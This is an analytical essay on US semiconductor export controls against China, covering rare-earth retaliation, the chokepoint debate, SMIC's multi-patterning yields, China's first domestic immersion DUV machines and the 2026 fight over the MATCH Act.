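In October 2025 China greatly widened its export controls, adding certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Washington also extended a pause on applying export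 controls to the affiliates of companies on its lists.

Rare earths helped China remove or delay new American restrictions, but the ban on EUV machines and narrower controls on design software stayed in place. As of June 2026, ESD Alliance was still telling its members that they needed a licence to supply any design software covered by US rules if they knew a customer would use it for an advanced chip to be made in China.

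The episode also exposes a gap in Miller's 2023 comment to William Blair that "you don't really need any Chinese products to produce a cutting-edge chip". Even if that was true, China could retaliate through a different industry, and a country that needs magnets for its cars can feel pressure to sell chip design software. His later comparison with manganese also needs qualifying, because a metal can become a chokepoint if one country does most of the mining and refining.

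### Does everyone become less secure?

In *Weaponized interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) named this kind of power the "chokepoint effect", by which states can deny their adversaries access to a network. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (October 2026) summarised an argument made with Newman and Yeling Tan that governments count the chokepoints they hold and those others hold over them, but do not ask what happens when every country builds up this power at once.

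The argument draws on the security dilemma, a theory about arms races. One country buys weapons to feel safer, its neighbour feels threatened and does the same, and both end up in more danger. In supply chains, an American restriction on chip tools gives China a reason to tighten its control of minerals, which gives the United States and Europe a reason to look for new restrictions. Companies are caught between these governments. An ASML vice-president said "I don't want to be choked" when told that the firm was a choke point.

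The events of 2025 fit this pattern well, but they don't show that American chip controls started it. Japanese importers reported that China had stopped shipping them rare earths in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat. Miller makes a similar point about chips, noting that Xi had been calling for less dependence on American technology since at least 2014. A security dilemma is also hard for one country to leave on its own, because China could still restrict rare earths if the United States gave up its chokepoints.

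Miller's advice in 2023 partly agreed with Farrell's. He told Noahpinion that he would be cautious about major new controls, in part because China still thought its best strategy was to spend billions of dollars a year on American chips. The letters of May 2025, which covered every design-software customer in China, were the sort of broad expansion he had warned about.

### Could chokepoints prevent a war?

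Pham and Scholten (2026) take a more hopeful view of dependence in *The Chain of Peace*, arguing that what countries trade matters more than how much. An invader can seize an oil field and pump the oil, but if China seized TSMC's fabs, it would still need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, and it could expect to lose all of them. In their view, Taiwan's protection comes from this network of suppliers, which they compare to a testudo, the Roman formation of interlocked shields.

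Their evidence comes partly from a peer-reviewed study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which compared international crises to see which escalated. It concluded that trade in complex supply chains is generally a stronger deterrent than other trade, because a conqueror cannot capture inputs that come from elsewhere. However, the semiconductor part of the study is a single case, and there has been no war over Taiwan's fabs to test the conclusion.

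Miller objects to the "silicon shield" argument because the gas trade did not restrain Russia, and the same objection applies here. Pham and Scholten answer that Russia could redirect much of its energy to other buyers, whereas China could not find another ASML. The difference is real, but it shows only that an invasion would be a poor way to get chips. China's leaders want Taiwan for political reasons, and they might accept the loss.

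The two sides also disagree about timing. A threat to cut off supplies can deter China only while China still has supplies to lose. Pham and Scholten therefore argue that broad export controls weaken the deterrent by pushing China to replace foreign suppliers before any war begins. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and state the conditions for lifting them. Asked about a similar idea by Noahpinion in 2023, Miller said the case for holding the controls back as a threat was not compelling, because the threat of sanctions had failed to stop Russia from attacking Ukraine. He preferred to slow China's military use of computing immediately.

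Pham and Scholten concede that the choice depends on when the danger is greatest. Someone who expects a crisis over Taiwan in the next few years has more reason to use the chokepoints now, while someone who expects the risk to last for decades has more reason to preserve China's dependence. But their advice comes too late for EUV, because China has never had the machines and threatening to withhold them adds little. China could still lose chips from Taiwan, design software and servicing for older tools.

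Miller doesn't think the United States can escape dependence either. According to Regan, he said in his February 2026 lecture that even the country with the largest share of the chip industry relies on Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China for critical links. He proposes building capacity at the few points where a cut-off would do the most harm. How much leverage each side keeps will then depend on how quickly the other can find substitutes. TBPN Digest's *Jordan Schneider on US-China AI tensions, rare earth retaliation* (2025) reports Miller as saying that the world is about to find out whether it is harder to build an EUV machine or a rare-earth industry.

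Older kinds of chip may be a Chinese chokepoint that worries Miller more than rare earths. In November 2025 he called China's rapid advance in these chips "more dangerous than rare earths", Wang and Chiang reported in *China's chip play*. Cars, appliances and factory machines all use them, and China can make them without EUV.

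## Have the controls held China back, or taught it to do without?

The controls have done both, to different degrees in different parts of the industry. SMIC is several years behind TSMC, and China can make only a handful of advanced lithography machines. But Chinese companies have gained ground in tools that are easier to replace, and SMIC makes fairly advanced chips, at great expense, with older Dutch machines. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill, the MATCH Act, that would restrict those machines too.

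### The case that the controls backfire

Miller's own point that engineers learn by running machines in real factories can support the objection. A new toolmaker struggles to find customers willing to let it learn at their expense. A Chinese fab manager who could buy an etching machine from Lam Research had little reason to risk wafers on one from its Chinese competitor AMEC. If Washington stops Lam from selling, the manager has to buy the Chinese machine, report its faults and wait for a better version. AMEC then gets revenue and factory experience that a subsidy could not easily provide. On this view, the controls removed the main obstacle to Chinese toolmakers' growth.

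Miller told Noahpinion in 2023 that this argument "gets the chronology backward", because China's leaders had been trying to end their reliance on the United States since at least 2014. Chinese planning documents support him. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* reports that in 2019 China's cabinet set a goal of meeting 80% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2030.

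Miller also asked why the controls would make Chinese policy work better than before. Funding was already vast and did not seem to have increased. He accepted that the controls might have changed relations between Chinese companies and their government in some useful way, but he had not seen anyone explain how.

The objection is about what factory managers buy, but Miller answers it with what the government wanted. Beijing could call for domestic tools for a decade while SMIC kept ordering American ones. His chronology doesn't show whether the controls made Chinese buyers accept domestic tools they had been avoiding.

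China's lithography targets provide a rough test of the controls' effect. Its first immersion DUV machines went into production in July 2026, at least a year and a half later than planned. Even if the controls sped up that work, it fell behind schedule.

### Miller's two measures

In the same interview Miller suggested tracking the competition by how fast leading Chinese firms improve their manufacturing compared with foreign ones, and by Chinese firms' share of China's own chip market. He thought market share was the more pressing measure in the short term.

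China has fallen further behind in chip manufacturing. TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, a lag of four years. TSMC reached 5 nanometres in 2020. SMIC was still developing its 5-nanometre process in April 2026, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres (2026) in *The Lithography Loophole*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), so its lag at that node is about six years. TSMC has since moved on to 3 and 2 nanometres. SMIC's lack of EUV is the most likely reason for the growing lag, since TSMC used EUV for its 5-nanometre chips.

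Market share is harder to interpret. Miller said in 2023 that foreign firms dominated China's chip market, and that electronics was the only major part of the Chinese economy without much pressure to "buy Chinese". He wondered whether Beijing would start pushing companies to accept worse chips because they were domestic.

Foreign companies' sales of AI processors in China have since shrunk, partly because of American restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors not to expect revenue from China and has stopped selling its H200 processor there. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

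Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025, but AEI says most of them used a stockpile of silicon made by TSMC. A Chinese brand can therefore take over the home market while still depending on a foreign factory, and that would count as progress towards independence by Miller's measure.

### How SMIC prints fine lines with old machines

The finest lines an immersion DUV machine can print are about 43 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats about every 86 nanometres. The finest wiring in a 7-nanometre-class chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to reach that spacing by multi-patterning.

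One method splits the pattern between two masks. The first exposure prints every other line, and the second prints the lines in between. Another method coats both sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls. Repeating the process turns two walls into four.

All of these methods require great accuracy. If the second of two exposures lands 3 nanometres to one side, one gap becomes 3 nanometres wider and the next 3 nanometres narrower, and the narrower gap may cause a short circuit.

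A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to AEI, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures for the dozen or so most critical layers. That adds roughly 12 to 36 exposures, each with its own coating and etching. If each of 36 extra cycles spoiled 1% of the chips, about 30% of otherwise working chips would fail.

AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of its chips work. If the extra cost applies to each wafer and 80% of TSMC's chips work, a working SMIC chip would cost nearly six times as much as one from TSMC.

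Intel chose to make a similar bet when it relied on immersion DUV and multi-patterning for its 10-nanometre chips, which were about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometre ones. Volume production came about three years late, and Intel lost its lead in manufacturing. Miller recounts in *Chip War* that Intel was slow to use EUV after helping to fund it, and that by 2020 half of the world's EUV machines were at TSMC.

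Intel's failure doesn't rule out SMIC's method, since TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV. Intel also had to compete with TSMC on cost and timing, whereas Huawei cannot legally use TSMC and has to accept what SMIC can make. Intel's experience is a better guide to what happens next, because each new node needs more exposures and leaves less room for error.

### How many AI chips could the old machines make?

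Fedasiuk and Torres estimated how much China could produce with the immersion machines it already has. ASML shipped 129 worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales, so China probably acquired about 90. At 275 wafers an hour, a machine running nonstop could make 2.4 million wafer passes a year. After allowing for multi-patterning, which they think takes one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC needs, they concluded that the 90 machines could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers.

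That figure looks somewhat high. Ninety machines at full speed would make 216 million passes a year. If TSMC needs 80 passes per wafer, SMIC would need 120 to 160, so those passes would be enough for 1.4 to 1.8 million wafers. Chipmakers usually print the less demanding layers on other machines, which would raise the total, but downtime would lower it.

Even so, the calculation leaves a wide margin. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its AI chips. If 80 large dies fit on a wafer and only 20% work, Huawei needs 100,000 wafers. The machines China bought in 2024 could print that many at a tenth of their theoretical capacity.

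Yet AEI puts China's current output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, so something other than the number of lithography machines must be holding it back. Many of the machines make memory or simpler chips. AEI also names memory and packaging as bottlenecks, although it considers processor die production the most important. If lithography is not the immediate limit, a ban on new machines would do little to reduce China's AI chip production in the next year or two. The ban would matter more later, as SMIC expanded and moved to nodes that need more exposures.

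The study also advocates tighter controls. Miller is a fellow at AEI, so the study is not a fully independent check on his views.

### Can Chinese toolmakers replace the foreign ones?

Chinese companies have made the most progress in etching and deposition. War on the Rocks reported that AMEC's sales in the third quarter of 2023 were 41% higher than in the same quarter of 2022, which ended a week before the first broad controls. That fits the theory that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers a protected market, but AMEC had already sent tools to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so it did not rely only on captive customers. Chinese fabs were also buying foreign equipment as fast as they could. ASML's sales to China in 2024 were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

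By the first half of 2026, China's share of ASML's sales had fallen to about 16%, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Likely causes are tighter Dutch rules, the end of Chinese stockpiling and ASML's growth in other countries. Chinese lithography machines cannot explain the drop, since they were only going into production that summer.

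James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that China's toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition. This is a weak comparison, because KLA mainly sells inspection machines and does not lead either field.

Lithography is the real test. News in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company, had begun producing immersion DUV machines surprised investors, and ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that only a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

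The forecast may still prove right, because production is small. About 20 machines are planned for 2027, after the five due in 2026, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026). ASML makes about 130 a year. China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking, so if the 25 new ones all worked as well as ASML's, they would add about 7% to that fleet by the end of 2027.

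They probably won't at first. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that the first five tools had reached customers for testing at 28 nanometres, which immersion DUV can print in a single exposure. In late October, *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, still said the tools might be delivered later in the year and called them "not yet production-ready".

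*China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (ANI, 2026) reports that Korean experts expect two to three years of testing. They put initial yields at 10–20%, compared with the 90% that profitable mass production requires. The machines also need photoresist, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion kind, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Its headline gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine that can make 7-nanometre chips.

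Chinese companies depend less on foreign tools for etching than for lithography, though export controls have covered both for years. Protection from foreign competition evidently helps local toolmakers most where they already have products to sell.

### The fight over the MATCH Act

ASML can still sell immersion machines to most Chinese buyers, as Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) point out in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is meant to change that by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to bring their rules into line with Washington's. If they refused, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' tools.

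The bill also covers servicing, which Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, describes as repairs, software updates and training. Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban would affect the hundreds of machines already in Chinese fabs. AEI says these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML staff. Chinese engineers could probably keep some running with used parts, but output and accuracy would suffer.

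Supporters argue that the United States and its allies blocked EUV but left the next best machine on sale. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) called older lithography equipment "the real threat", a greater one than the Chinese EUV prototype. AEI would go further than the bill in one respect, by controlling machines according to what they can do, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose. SMIC has been testing whether a lithography tool designed for 28-nanometre chips can make 7-nanometre ones.

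ASML says the bill would speed up the development of Chinese tools, the Chinese news site ifeng reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, 2026). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of the company's sales are at risk, so it has an interest in saying this. The evidence only partly supports its argument. China developed an immersion machine while its fabs could still buy ASML's, so access to foreign tools did not prevent a Chinese substitute. But Aishengna has had to compete with a better product, and a ban would give it every customer in the country.

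The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*). The EU's trade commissioner has also voiced serious concerns, and AEI concedes that the measures would cause deep friction with the Netherlands and probably Chinese retaliation.

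Chiu's article supports action on servicing under existing American rules, which he argues already allow Washington to respond. He says foreign servicing is helping China improve its own immersion tools. If he is right about the rules, the administration could act without the new law, but it could also reverse that step as quickly as it reversed the restrictions on design software in 2025, while a statute would be harder to trade away.

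Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed. By then negotiators had replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement for American permission. How strict that requirement is would depend on who grants the licences, so it could become something else to bargain over. Congress had not yet voted on the package when Jetten announced a direct appeal to its members, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December.

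### What is a delay worth?

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the think tank CSIS, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

Miller never promised that controls would do more than delay China. He told Noahpinion in 2023 that the United States had few ways to influence China's military capabilities over the next five to ten years, and that slowing its chip industry was a plausible one. He also said that "in the long run, whichever country innovates most rapidly will succeed." His proposals included a permanent tax credit for chip factories, faster building permits, more money for prototypes, and visas to attract semiconductor workers from China. He and Wessner therefore agree on the limits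 of controls. A delay matters most if, as Miller fears, there is a crisis over Taiwan within the decade.

Miller's advice on the controls has changed less than it may seem. In 2023 he was cautious about major new ones, but in December 2025 he opposed letting Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. The H200 is more powerful than the chips that Washington restricted in October 2022, so he was defending an existing limit, not asking for a wider one. In 2026 he judged that China might be leading in AI if there had been no controls. Nobody can test that directly, but China makes so few AI chips that it is plausible if computing power limits AI progress as much as he thinks.

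The MATCH Act is a harder case for Miller's 2023 position because it would extend the controls to older technology. He was cautious partly because China could more easily replace less advanced American tools. That is a good argument against restricting ordinary etching machines, but a weaker one against restricting immersion lithography machines, since China's replacement has barely begun to ship.
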